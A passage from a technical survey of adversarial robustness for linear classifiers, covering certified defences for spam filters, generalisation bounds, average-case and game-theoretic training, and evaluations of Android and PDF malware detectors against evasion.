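| Replacement | q − 1 + p^K | 91.0% |
| Insertion | q·p^K | 84.7% |
| Deletion | 1 − (1 − q)/p^K | 70.5% |

AdaptDel raises the deletion rate p for longer texts, which remain recognisable after losing a larger share of their words. Huang and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including one of SpamAssassin emails. Compared with earlier fixed-rate methods, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50%, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. The number of different texts within the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to about five more edits in a message of 230 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, because allowing one more replacement multiplies the number of texts by millions.

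When an attacker can alter both words and numbers, separate certificates for the two are not enough, because each assumes that the other stays the same. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate by randomly replacing categories and adding random noise to numbers. They tested it with a linear SVM on ADULT, a census dataset for predicting income. When the attacker could change only the numbers, over 30% of examples were correctly classified with a certificate for shifts of length up to 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categories, no certificate covered shifts longer than 0.75.

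The original linear SVM has an exact certificate that needs no sampling. A program can subtract from the SVM's score the two largest reductions that changing a category can cause, and then the length of the numerical shift times the length of the numerical weights. Smoothing uses only the vote share, not this structure, and assumes the least favourable model that could have produced that share. It therefore works for any model, but Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be too pessimistic. Smoothing is also slow. On a large model that checks combinations of text and images for unsafe content, their default method took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end GPU. Because the program estimates the vote share from a sample, the smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the designer chooses in advance.

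*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) brings smoothing to Windows programs, by removing groups of features and adding noise to others.

### A bound for unseen messages

Guaranteeing a limit on the share of future messages that an attacker could get past a filter requires an assumption about where those messages come from. Dekel and colleagues assume that training and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the attacker alters only the future ones. They also assume that every feature value lies between −1 and 1, and omit the bias term for simplicity.

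Let R(w) be the risk under attack, the probability that some permitted deletion makes the classifier mislabel a new example. The feature values v_j and V(J), the least surviving value P and the weight limit C are the same as in their linear program. Let L(w) be the margin loss, the share of training examples for which some permitted deletion leaves a margin below κ·V(J)/P. The designer chooses C, the margin parameter κ and a failure probability δ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector within the limit then satisfies

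R(w) ≤ L(w) + √(2·L(w)·β/(n − 1)) + 2β/(n − 1)

where β = ln(n/δ) + Σ_j ln max(4PC/(κ·v_j), 1)

The designer can compute L(w) from the training data. The quantity β measures how much freedom the weights have. Each feature adds a term to β, so it grows roughly in proportion to d, and more training examples offset this growth. The term ln(n/δ) increases as the failure probability δ is made smaller, but it is usually minor. A larger κ lowers β but makes the test on the training examples harder to pass. The middle term disappears if no training example fails the test.

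The bound holds simultaneously for all weight vectors within the limit, so it also applies to FDROP or an ordinary SVM if none of their weights exceeds C. The attacker's budget N affects β only through P. A larger N lowers β slightly, but its main effect is to raise L(w), because more training examples fail.

For Spambase, n is 4,601 and d is 57. Suppose each feature has value 1 and lies between −1 and 1 after scaling, with N = 10, C = 1, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Then P is 47 and 4PC/κ is 376, which has a logarithm of 5.93. The 57 features add 338.0 to β and the term ln(n/δ) adds 11.4, so β is 349.4. If the margin loss is zero, the bound is

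R(w) ≤ 2 × 349.4 / 4,600 ≈ 0.15

If every training email keeps the required margin whichever ten features the attacker deletes, then with 95% confidence the attacker can get at most 15% of new emails misclassified. Dekel and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which gives 7.3%. Both figures assume zero margin loss, which is optimistic for real email. If 10% of the training emails don't keep the margin, the simpler bound rises to 38%.

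For 4,000 emails and 200,000 features, with the other settings unchanged, β is about 2.9 million and the bound is about 1,400. The bound is uninformative here because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Other settings would not help. To pass the test after the full attack, an example needs a margin of κ from P features that contribute at most C each, so PC/κ must be at least 1. Each feature then adds at least ln 4, or 1.39, to β. The last term of the bound is therefore below 1 only with at least about 2.8 training examples per feature, or over 550,000 emails for 200,000 features. The mailbox experiment was far below this ratio, and FDROP still did better than an ordinary SVM there, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a classifier will fail.

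### Why the bound holds

The argument uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a classifier drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Dekel and colleagues first draw a box around w in which each weight moves by at most κ·v_j/(2P) and stays between −C and C. Because no feature value exceeds 1, each feature's contribution changes by at most the same amount, so the total change over any surviving set J is at most κ·V(J)/(2P), half the required margin. If w passes the test on an example, every weight vector in the box keeps at least half the required margin. If w mislabels an attacked example, every weight vector in the box fails the test even when only half the margin is required.

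The PAC-Bayesian theorem then compares the box with the set of all permitted weights. The more tightly the training data have narrowed down the weights, the larger the possible gap between training and test error. For uniform distributions, the theorem measures this narrowing by the logarithm of the set's volume divided by the box's volume. The full range for each weight has length 2C, and the corresponding side of the box has length at least κ·v_j/(2P), even when w_j is at the edge of the range, so their ratio is at most 4PC/(κ·v_j), which is the expression in β. The theorem bounds the error of a random classifier from the box, and the comparison between w and its neighbours extends the bound to w.

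The argument depends on the required margin being proportional to V(J), as it is in the linear program. Dekel and colleagues also found a limit on each weight the most natural choice for this proof.

### Bounds for the perceptron

Dekel and colleagues bound the worst-case loss that their modified perceptron uses in training, rather than its error rate. This loss is at least 1 whenever an attacker can cause a mistake.

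Each example incurs a loss under the current weights before the update. If the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, the average loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights within the limit by at most

C·√(2(d + 1)/n)

This excess is called the regret, and the bound holds for any sequence of examples, random or not. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the best fixed ones, which is at most (d + 1)C² at the start, including the bias. If the current weights have a higher loss than the best ones, an update with step size τ reduces the squared distance by at least 2τ times the difference in loss, minus 2τ². Cutting a weight back to the limit never increases the distance. Since the squared distance cannot become negative, the total by which the losses exceed those of the best weights is limited.

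If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the averaged classifier's expected loss on a new example exceeds the lowest possible expected loss within the limit by at most

(3C + φ)·√(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/n)

where φ is the total value of all features divided by P. With the Spambase settings, this is 0.69. For 4,000 emails and 200,000 features it is about 40, so this bound is also empty.

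An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound for large vocabularies. In a single pass, each example tests weights that do not yet depend on it, so the average loss during training is a fair measure of performance on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged classifier's expected loss is at most that average plus

(2C + φ)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This expression depends on d only through a small effect on φ. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.06 for both 57 and 200,000 features. A designer can therefore get a meaningful bound even with far more words than emails, provided that the losses recorded during training are low, which is not guaranteed. Lowering them may require a larger C, because the absolute feature values add up to at most 1. With C = 10 and 4,000 emails, the added term is already 0.41.

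### From deleted to corrupted features

Dekel and colleagues also proved that protection against deletion carries over to an attacker who chooses up to N features but cannot choose their new values. Random noise between −1 and 1, with an average of zero, replaces each chosen feature. All features have value 1. Let ε be a small probability, and choose a margin γ of at least

C·√(2N·ln(1/ε))

The probability of a mistake under this corruption is then at most ε plus the probability that some permitted deletion leaves a margin below γ·V(J)/P. The PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds the second probability if the designer tests the training examples with γ + κ in place of κ.

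The proof treats corruption as deletion followed by noise. Each corrupted feature adds a random amount between −C and C to the margin, and these amounts partly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, implies that their sum lowers the margin by γ or more with probability at most ε.

For N = 10, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, γ is 7.7. An attacker who could also choose the values could lower the margin by 10, so the cancellation makes little difference. With 1,000 corrupted features, γ is 77, while an attacker who chose the values could lower the margin by 1,000. Dekel and colleagues conclude that with enough redundant features, a classifier can withstand about as much random corruption as deletion. This conclusion applies to a faulty sensor but not to a spammer, who decides what to write in place of a deleted word.

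### Later theory of adversarial generalisation

Later researchers have mostly measured the freedom of a classifier by its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best permitted classifier can match random labels on the training inputs. The better the match, the more the training and test errors can differ. Yin and colleagues calculated how much this complexity increases for linear classifiers when an attacker can shift every feature by up to r. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the result to shifts measured in other norms.

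If the chosen norm of the weights is at most W, the attack adds at most r·W/(2√n) times a factor that depends on the two norms:

| Limit on the attacker's shift | Limit on the sum of absolute weights | Limit on the length of w | Limit on the largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most r | 1 | √d | d |
| The shift has length at most r | 1 | 1 | √d |
| The absolute changes add up to at most r | 1 | 1 | 1 |

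Awasthi and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same factors, so a sharper analysis cannot remove the dependence on d. Measuring the weights by the dual norm of the attack always gives a factor of 1. Limiting the largest weight, as Dekel and colleagues do against deletion, gives the worst factor of the three when the attacker can shift every feature. With the 206,908 words of the mailbox experiment, the ordinary SVM penalty gives a factor of 455 for such shifts.

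However, the meaning of W differs between columns. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over d features, its absolute weights add up to √d, so a limit on their sum helps only if a sparse classifier fits the data. In experiments with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, Yin and colleagues found that penalising the absolute weights reduced the gap between training and test error under attack. The gap grew with the number of features.

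If no feature value exceeds 1, deleting K features changes the input by at most K in total. The last row of the table therefore covers deletion with r = K, but it overstates the damage to messages with few useful features to delete.

*Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* considers a stronger attacker, who can change up to K features to any value. This attacker can defeat an ordinary linear classifier with a single change, since any feature with a nonzero weight can be made to outweigh all the others. The paper therefore studies truncated classifiers, which discard the K largest and K smallest values of w_j·x_j and add up the rest. With x = (1, 1, 1, 1), weights (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4) and K = 1, the truncated score is 1.4. If the attacker changes the first feature to −100, the ordinary score falls to −68.2, but the truncated score falls only to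 1.1.

Suppose training finds the truncated classifier with the fewest errors under attack on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate under attack on new data exceeds that of the best truncated classifier by at most

c·√(d·ln(e·n·[(d choose 2K) + (d choose 2)]/d)/n) + 5·√(2·ln(8/δ)/n)

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm and c is an unspecified constant. The bound holds for any data distribution if K is less than d/2 and n is greater than d + 1. For large d, it requires roughly d·K·ln d training examples, so it has the same difficulty with large vocabularies as the PAC-Bayesian bound. It also assumes that training exactly minimises the number of errors, which is a non-convex problem, whereas FDROP's training problem is convex.

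More recent theory has moved towards neural networks. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) proves a bound for networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm. Its attacker uses the fast gradient sign method, which may not find the worst shift for a network.

### What no bound covers

All these results depend on the designer's choice of perturbation set. A message certified against one deletion can still get a different label after one insertion, as in the example with weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) when the attacker inserts a fifth feature with weight −3. A budget that is too low causes a similar failure. If a message's margin comes equally from six words, the prediction holds after five deletions, but the sixth leaves no margin. Dekel and colleagues expect spammers to keep damaging features until the designer has to create new ones and retrain,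 and they argue that a robust classifier delays this.

A guarantee that the prediction will not change is harmful when the edit changes the true label. For example, the alternative five-word filter, with weights of 0.6 and −0.6, is certified to block the home-loan advertisement after any one deletion. Deleting "refinance" turns the advertisement into the legitimate newsletter, so the certificate also proves that the filter blocks the newsletter. The risk bounds have the same limitation, because they count a change of prediction as a mistake even when the edit has changed the true label.

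The bounds for unseen data also do not hold if the unedited messages come from a different source than the training messages, as in Pfahringer's test with a second mailbox. A certificate for a message in the new mailbox is still valid, because it depends only on the classifier and the message, but the predicted label it certifies is more likely to be wrong.

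## Alternatives to the worst case: random corruption and strategic games

FDROP trains against the most damaging set of deletions, which random faults almost never produce. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) object that worst-case training minimises the loss in a situation that seldom occurs, and they instead minimise the average loss over random changes.

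Kantarcioglu and Xi raised a second objection, that minimax training ignores what the attacker wants. Some researchers therefore model spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer have separate objectives.

### Averaging over random deletions

Suppose each feature of a training example goes missing independently with probability q. Marginalised corrupted features (MCF), the method of van der Maaten and colleagues, chooses the weights that minimise the expected loss on what remains, summed over the training examples. A program could approximate this by training on many randomly corrupted copies of each example, but for some losses a formula gives the exact expected loss, which is equivalent to using infinitely many copies. On Amazon book reviews, the error rate fell as van der Maaten and colleagues added more copies, and the exact formula gave the lowest error.

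The derivation is shortest for the squared loss, (w·x̃ − y)². To keep the average score the same, MCF divides each surviving feature by 1 − q. Feature j then has mean x_j and variance q/(1 − q)·x_j². The expected squared distance between a random score and y is the squared distance between the mean score and y, plus the variance of the score. Because the deletions are independent, the variances of the features' contributions add up:

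E[(w·x̃ − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ_j w_j²·x_j²

Summing over the examples and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights directly:

w = (Σ_i x_i·x_iᵀ + q/(1 − q)·D)⁻¹ · Σ_i y_i·x_i

Here x_i·x_iᵀ is the d × d matrix of products between the features of example i, and D is a diagonal matrix whose j-th diagonal entry is Σ_i x_ij². *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014), a longer account of the method, gives the factor as q(1 − q), but the variance it lists for this kind of corruption gives q/(1 − q). Leaving out the division by 1 − q would multiply all the weights by 1/(1 − q), which would not change any predicted label if the classifier has no bias.

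The extra term favours even weights, as FDROP does. The weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4) both give x = (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 2.5, but with q = 0.5 the extra term is 6.25 for the first classifier and 1.63 for the second. But the term squares each contribution, so the first classifier's third feature, which contributes −1 to the score, increases the term as much as its second, which contributes 1. FDROP with K = 2 counts only the two features whose deletion would do the most harm, here the first and second.

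Other kinds of noise lead to other penalties. Adding Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² to every feature gives the extra term σ²‖w‖², the ordinary penalty on squared weights. Xu and colleagues derived the SVM's penalty from a worst-case attacker with a shared allowance, so the same kind of penalty can have both a worst-case and an average-case justification. For word counts, MCF can replace each count with a random one from a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The extra term is then Σ_j w_j²·x_j, and there is no q to choose. This is a random counterpart to the rescaling in FSCALE and shares its limitation that a count of zero stays at zero.

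### The connection with dropout

Dropout trains a neural network while deleting randomly chosen inputs or internal units at each step. MCF with random deletion applies the same idea to the inputs of a linear classifier, but computes the average loss over the deletions instead of sampling them.

The expected hinge loss has no comparably simple formula, so van der Maaten and colleagues used other losses for classification. For the exponential loss, exp(−y(w·x)), the average is a product with one factor per feature:

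Π_j [q + (1 − q)·exp(−y·w_j·x_j/(1 − q))]

For the logistic loss, training minimises an upper bound on the average, the logarithm of 1 plus this product. The running time remains proportional to the number of examples, but computing a gradient takes about twice as long as usual for the exponential loss and ten times as long for the logistic loss.

The logistic version also shows how dropout differs from an ordinary penalty. To a close approximation, dropout adds a term for each example that is proportional to the variance of the score under deletion, multiplied by the uncertainty of the predicted label. An unstable score therefore adds little to the penalty when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

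Random deletion can also improve accuracy on intact data. Van der Maaten and colleagues found that MCF reduced errors on five of six document collections. Errors fell by up to 22% on Amazon reviews, where the best deletion probability was about 0.8 or 0.9. They suggest that few words in a review reveal the writer's opinion, so heavy deletion keeps the classifier from relying on irrelevant ones. Above 0.9, the error rate rose sharply.

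### Random deletions at test time

To compare MCF with FDROP, van der Maaten and colleagues trained on all 60,000 MNIST images to distinguish ten digits, then randomly deleted up to 90% of the pixels in the test images. With half the pixels deleted, MCF reduced the error rate by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss.

With the logistic loss, MCF made fewer errors than FDROP at every deletion rate, but with the other two losses it did so only when many pixels were missing. FDROP was only modestly better than an ordinary SVM. The choice of loss does not explain MCF's lead, because without MCF the logistic loss did worse than the hinge loss on these images. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* also found an advantage over FDROP with the hinge loss.

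Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to train for the average case than for the worst case when features go missing at test time. Their experiment supports this for random deletion, since the test images lost pixels in exactly the way that MCF assumes, but they did not test deletion by an attacker. They also chose q separately for each deletion rate, using validation images with the same damage, so they tuned MCF with the kind of advance information that Globerson and Roweis had used for FDROP.

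### When to train for the average

Suppose one filter relies on a single word and catches all spam that contains it, while another spreads its weights over many weaker words and misses 10% of spam, whichever single word is deleted. If 5% of spam lacks the strong word, the first filter misses only that 5% and is the better choice. If spammers learn to leave the word out, it misses all spam. Average-case training with a small q can select the first filter because it counts each failure in proportion to its probability, whereas worst-case training with K = 1 selects the second.

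Average-case training should therefore outperform worst-case training when faults are accidental, roughly independent and about as frequent as the designer expects. It can also use information that a single budget K leaves out, such as how often each sensor fails, by giving each feature its own deletion probability.

Average-case training such as MCF should do worse than worst-case training when an attacker chooses the deletions, as suggested by the test of walking robots without their most important sensor reading. It can also do worse without an attacker if the faults are not independent. For example, a word such as "hurricane" can disappear from all spam at once, but MCF assumes that each message loses it independently with probability q.

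### A spammer with other aims

Unlike random deletion, the second alternative keeps the attacker, but it drops the assumption that the attacker gains whatever the filter loses. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the example of a fraudster who profits from stolen account details. The email provider wants to catch the fraudster's messages while blocking almost no legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate bank letter, for instance, harms the provider but earns the fraudster nothing.

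Their game has two players, the learner and a single player that stands for all senders, honest and dishonest. The learner chooses w, and at the same time the senders replace each message x_i by an altered version x̃_i. If every message counts equally, the players' costs are

- learner: (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(y_i(w·x̃_i)) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²
- senders: (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(−w·x̃_i) + ρ_S · (1/n) · Σ_i ½‖x̃_i − x_i‖²

The loss ℓ is large for negative arguments and close to zero for large positive ones. Every sender wants to reach the inbox, so the senders' loss is high whenever a message has a positive score, whatever its label. The constant ρ_L sets the learner's penalty on large weights, and ρ_S sets the senders' penalty for changing their messages. The two losses are identical for legitimate mail, where y = −1, so the players are opposed only over spam.

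Since neither player sees the other's choice, Brückner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth and the players choose from bounded, convex sets. If there are several, the learner could prepare for one while the senders play another, and the result could be arbitrarily bad for both.

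Brückner and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition for a single equilibrium. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as they do when both players use the logistic loss, and ρ_L must be at least 1/ρ_S when all messages count equally. So if senders can change their messages easily, the learner must penalise large weights more heavily to meet the condition. In tests, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the condition failed by a factor of up to 4. When it failed by a factor of 8 or 16, some runs did not converge or moved towards different equilibria.

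The first published version of this result, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found an error in the proof. Brückner and Scheffer had split a matrix of second derivatives into two parts, each with eigenvalues whose real parts were all positive, and wrongly concluded that the sum had the same property. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), and with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1), each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. The 2012 condition has a new proof.

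### The Nash SVM

The hinge loss has a kink, so it does not meet the smoothness requirement. For their Nash SVM, Brückner and colleagues replace it with a loss that bends gradually around a margin of zero. For a margin m and a chosen constant s, the loss is

- −m, if m is below −s
- (s − m)/2 − (s/π)·cos(πm/(2s)), if m is between −s and s
- 0, if m is above s

With this loss, the condition for a unique equilibrium is that ρ_L is strictly greater than 1/ρ_S.

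Setting the derivative of the senders' cost to zero shows how they respond to given weights:

x̃_i = x_i − (g_i/ρ_S)·w

The number g_i is the slope of the senders' loss at the new score. It is 1 for a message that the filter clearly blocks and 0 for one that safely passes, so the senders don't change messages that safely pass. They move a blocked message in the direction opposite to the weights, which lowers its score by at most ‖w‖²/ρ_S. Larger weights therefore lead to larger changes, whereas the attacker in FDROP can delete K words whatever the weights are.

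For the original five-word filter, ‖w‖² is 3.06. With ρ_S = 2, the senders lower the home-loan advertisement's score from 1.8 to 0.27 if s is less than 0.27, and the filter still blocks it. Their edits include removing half a "refinance" and adding half a "draft". Like AD-SVM, the game allows fractional edits that no real message could contain, but it does cover insertion, because a word's count can rise from zero.

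### Four collections of email

Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash SVM on four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails each, sorted by date. One came from an email provider, one from public mailing lists with added spam, and one from the researchers' own mail. The fourth was TREC 2007, a public collection covering only about three months. They trained on small samples of the oldest emails and divided the later ones into 20 successive periods, which gave 80 comparisons of F1 scores across the four collections.

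They trained their Invar-SVM on the assumption that a spammer could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. The table gives the number of comparisons in which one classifier was significantly better than the other.

| First classifier | Second classifier | First better | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash SVM | Invar-SVM | 57 | 3 |
| Nash SVM | Ordinary SVM | 65 | 2 |
| Nash logistic regression | Invar-SVM | 57 | 5 |
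| Invar-SVM | Ordinary SVM | 20 | 30 |
| SVM with the smoothed loss, no game | Ordinary SVM | 0 | 53 |

The smoothed loss can't be the source of the gain, because using it alone made the SVM worse, as the last row shows. The Nash classifiers gained least on TREC 2007, probably because spam changed little in three months.

The comparison does not show that modelling the spammer's aims improved the results, because Invar-SVM was trained only against deletion, while the Nash SVM was also trained against insertion. During training, the Nash SVM's simulated senders added an average of 7 to 18 words per spam message, depending on the collection, and removed 7 to 24. A worst-case SVM that allowed insertions might have closed some of the gap. In legitimate mail, the simulated senders' cost functions kept changes below one word per message on average, although the game allowed larger changes. One-sided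 training has to impose this restriction explicitly.

In a separate test, Brückner and colleagues let the simulated senders respond as the game predicts. On the provider's email, the response lowered the ordinary SVM's F1 score from 95.5% to 92.8%, while the Nash SVM scored 93.9% with and without it. The Nash SVM therefore scored 1.6 points lower than the ordinary SVM on unaltered mail, but on the other three collections the two were within half a point of each other.

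The Nash classifiers took up to 150 times as long to train as their ordinary counterparts, and their advantage shrank as the number of training emails grew.

### When the attacker sees the filter first

A spammer who can test messages against a filter does not have to choose blindly. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, described this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The learner publishes w, and the senders then choose their changes. In his doctoral thesis, Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, writes the learner's problem as

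minimise over w:  max over X̃ in A(w) of the learner's cost

where X̃ is a full set of altered messages and A(w) contains the senders' cheapest responses to w. If several responses are equally cheap, the learner prepares for the most harmful of them.

Minimax training is a special case of a strategic game in which the senders gain exactly what the learner loses and can choose any version in the perturbation set P(x_i) without penalty. Their best responses are then the most damaging versions, and the problem becomes the minimax objective. Senders with other aims make only the changes that serve those aims. For the same weights and possible changes, the learner's loss is then no higher than in the worst case.

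The Stackelberg game's realism makes it harder to solve. It is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem is a constraint of another, and such problems are NP-hard in general even when everything in them is linear. Brückner simplifies it by letting features take any value. The senders' response is then the same shift along w as in the Nash SVM, so the program needs only one extra number per message. But the problem is still not convex, so his solver may stop at a local minimum, whereas solving FDROP's quadratic program always gives a global minimum.

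For squared losses, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) offers a way around this difficulty. In its version of the game, the attacker wants to bring the score of each example close to a target z without moving the example far. If the penalty on movement is γ times the squared distance, the score after the attack is

(γ·(w·x) + ‖w‖²·z) / (γ + ‖w‖²)

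This is a weighted average of the original score and the target. The weights appear in the denominator, so the learner's objective is not convex, but the method is designed to find the global optimum.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) places Stackelberg games in a broader theory of models that change the data they later have to predict. The theory describes how the data respond to the chosen weights, and in a Stackelberg game that response is the attacker's best response.

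### Random strategies and a different result

Attackers often add random text, and a defender can also randomise a filter's weights to hide their exact values. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extended the Nash game so that the learner chooses a probability distribution over its weights and the attacker chooses one over the altered examples. Each player minimises its own expected loss.

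Rota Bulò and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker than the one in the earlier email comparison. This attacker knew each classifier's weights and changed the words that lowered the score most, up to a fixed number per message. The researchers set the false-alarm rate to 1% and measured how much spam from TREC 2007 each classifier still caught. Without an attack, all the classifiers did about equally well. Under attack, Invar-SVM and the randomised Nash SVM caught more spam than the ordinary SVM, but the original Nash SVM did not. The same pattern appeared for malware in PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords.

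Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the result to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more words. The evenness may come from a limit on the weights rather than from randomness. Each weight could have a variance of at most 0.001, so the learner's weights were nearly fixed. Their averages also had to stay between −W and W for a chosen W. Dekel and colleagues had used a similar limit without randomness, also to protect against deletion.

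The two spam results are compatible because they come from different tests. Brückner and colleagues used real later mail, whose senders had never seen the classifiers being tested, while Rota Bulò and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the weights. Invar-SVM coped much worse than the Nash SVM with gradual change but resisted the direct attack better. The settings also differed, as Rota Bulò and colleagues chose K and the other constants to give the best average detection over all attack strengths, which suits a method designed for attacks.

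### What the worst-case model does not need to know

The games depend on knowledge that a designer may not have. Brückner and colleagues justify the Nash solution by assuming that both players know both cost functions, act rationally and move at the same time, and that only one equilibrium exists. A spammer who earns more from each sale than the designer assumed will accept larger changes, which the classifier may not withstand. The worst-case model requires only the set of possible edits, and its guarantees hold whatever the spammer wants. A designer can still compute a certificate for a linear Nash SVM after training, but the training does not optimize for one.

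A designer can also make worst-case training less pessimistic by lowering the budget K. K is easy to interpret as the number of words a spammer can change, whereas ρ_S is a penalty weight with no obvious unit. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate ρ_S reliably from recent mail, because changing it hardly affected the F1 score on their held-out emails. They instead used a fixed value for each Nash classifier.

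Even with a carefully chosen K, a worst-case SVM can still perform poorly if its set contains the wrong kind of edit. Brückner and colleagues selected K = 25 on held-out emails, and Invar-SVM still did worse than the ordinary SVM more often than it did better. They did not test a worst-case SVM with a shared budget for insertions and deletions, which would have shown how much of the Nash SVM's lead came from the game and how much from allowing more kinds of edit.

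## Tests on malware and document classifiers

The guarantees for deletion, insertion and rescaling cover changes to a feature vector. A real attacker has to change a message, a document or an app, which must still work afterwards. This distinction matters little for a bag-of-words spam filter, because adding a word to a message changes one count. In malware detection, one edit to a file can change many features, and many changes to the vector cannot be produced by any working file.

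Suppose a detector gives a malicious document a score of 1.5, all of it from a feature that records an embedded script. An attacker who could change one entry of the feature vector would set this feature to zero, which lowers the score to 0. But deleting the script from the document would also remove the attack. Inserting an illustrated page keeps the script and switches on three features, for an image, a font and a link. If each has a weight of −0.6, the score falls to −0.3. A budget of one changed feature (K = 1) therefore covers the deletion, which is useless to the attacker, but not the insertion, which is easy to make.

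In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the vectors the feature space and the files the problem space. Side-effect features are those that change as a by-product of an edit, such as the font and the link in the example if the attacker only wanted to add the image. An attack is realisable if it produces a working file.

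### Bounded weights in an Android detector

Drebin is a linear SVM that detects Android malware from yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions its code calls. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, made it harder to evade by adding limits on every weight. Their Sec-SVM minimises the ordinary SVM objective under the constraint

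w_j^min ≤ w_j ≤ w_j^max for every j

The limits work like the L∞ regularisation that Dekel and colleagues used against deletion, but Sec-SVM keeps the squared penalty and does not simulate edits in its training loss. A designer can set tighter limits for features that are easier to change, but Demontis and colleagues used one upper and one lower limit for all features in their experiments. They tried magnitudes of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and chose between them mainly by accuracy, with a small bonus for resisting simulated attacks.

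The largest absolute weight, which limits how much any one change can lower an app's score, was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. To lower the score by 5, an attacker needs at least two changes against the ordinary SVM and at least ten against Sec-SVM.

Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps from a collection of 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious ones, and averaged the results over ten runs. The simulated attacker knew the weights and could add any feature, but could remove only features that came from the app's code. Removing features from the manifest, where an app declares its permissions and components, might stop the app from working. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's after 15. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. A version that used only manifest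 features, which are hard to remove, did significantly worse even without an attack.

With enough changes, a malicious app's vector becomes almost the same as a harmless one's, and no classifier can tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected that it would be hard to make that many changes without breaking the app.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested that expectation with working apps. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed that the attacker knew the detector's weights. Every modified app that their software managed to build evaded detection, whether the detector was the ordinary SVM or Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the apps that evaded it differed little in their overall statistics from those that evaded the ordinary SVM. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds.

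Sec-SVM also lost more accuracy in this experiment. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Pierazzi and colleagues had set the largest permitted weight to 0.25, after allowing the AUC to fall by at most 2%. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a small loss in AUC can come with a much larger loss of detection at the threshold a detector uses.

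Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM, because changing more features does not necessarily require a larger change to the file. A designer should therefore define the perturbation set by edits to the file and include every feature that each edit changes.

With such a set, the worst-case loss of a linear SVM is still convex in the weights, because the proof by Teo and colleagues holds for any set of changes. Finding the worst edits can be harder. If no two edits change the same feature, the attacker does best by choosing the K edits that lower the score most. But if two edits add the same font, the font lowers the score only once, so ranking the edits separately can miss the worst combination. A program can still compute an upper bound on the damage by counting a shared feature once for each edit that changes it and ignoring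 side effects that raise the score.

### Training on vectors or on working documents

A defender could avoid modelling these dependencies by training on real evasive files, but producing them takes far more computation than changing feature vectors. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches on four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and Hidost use a document's structure, such as the kinds of object it contains and how they are connected. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords occur. One uses numerical features, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

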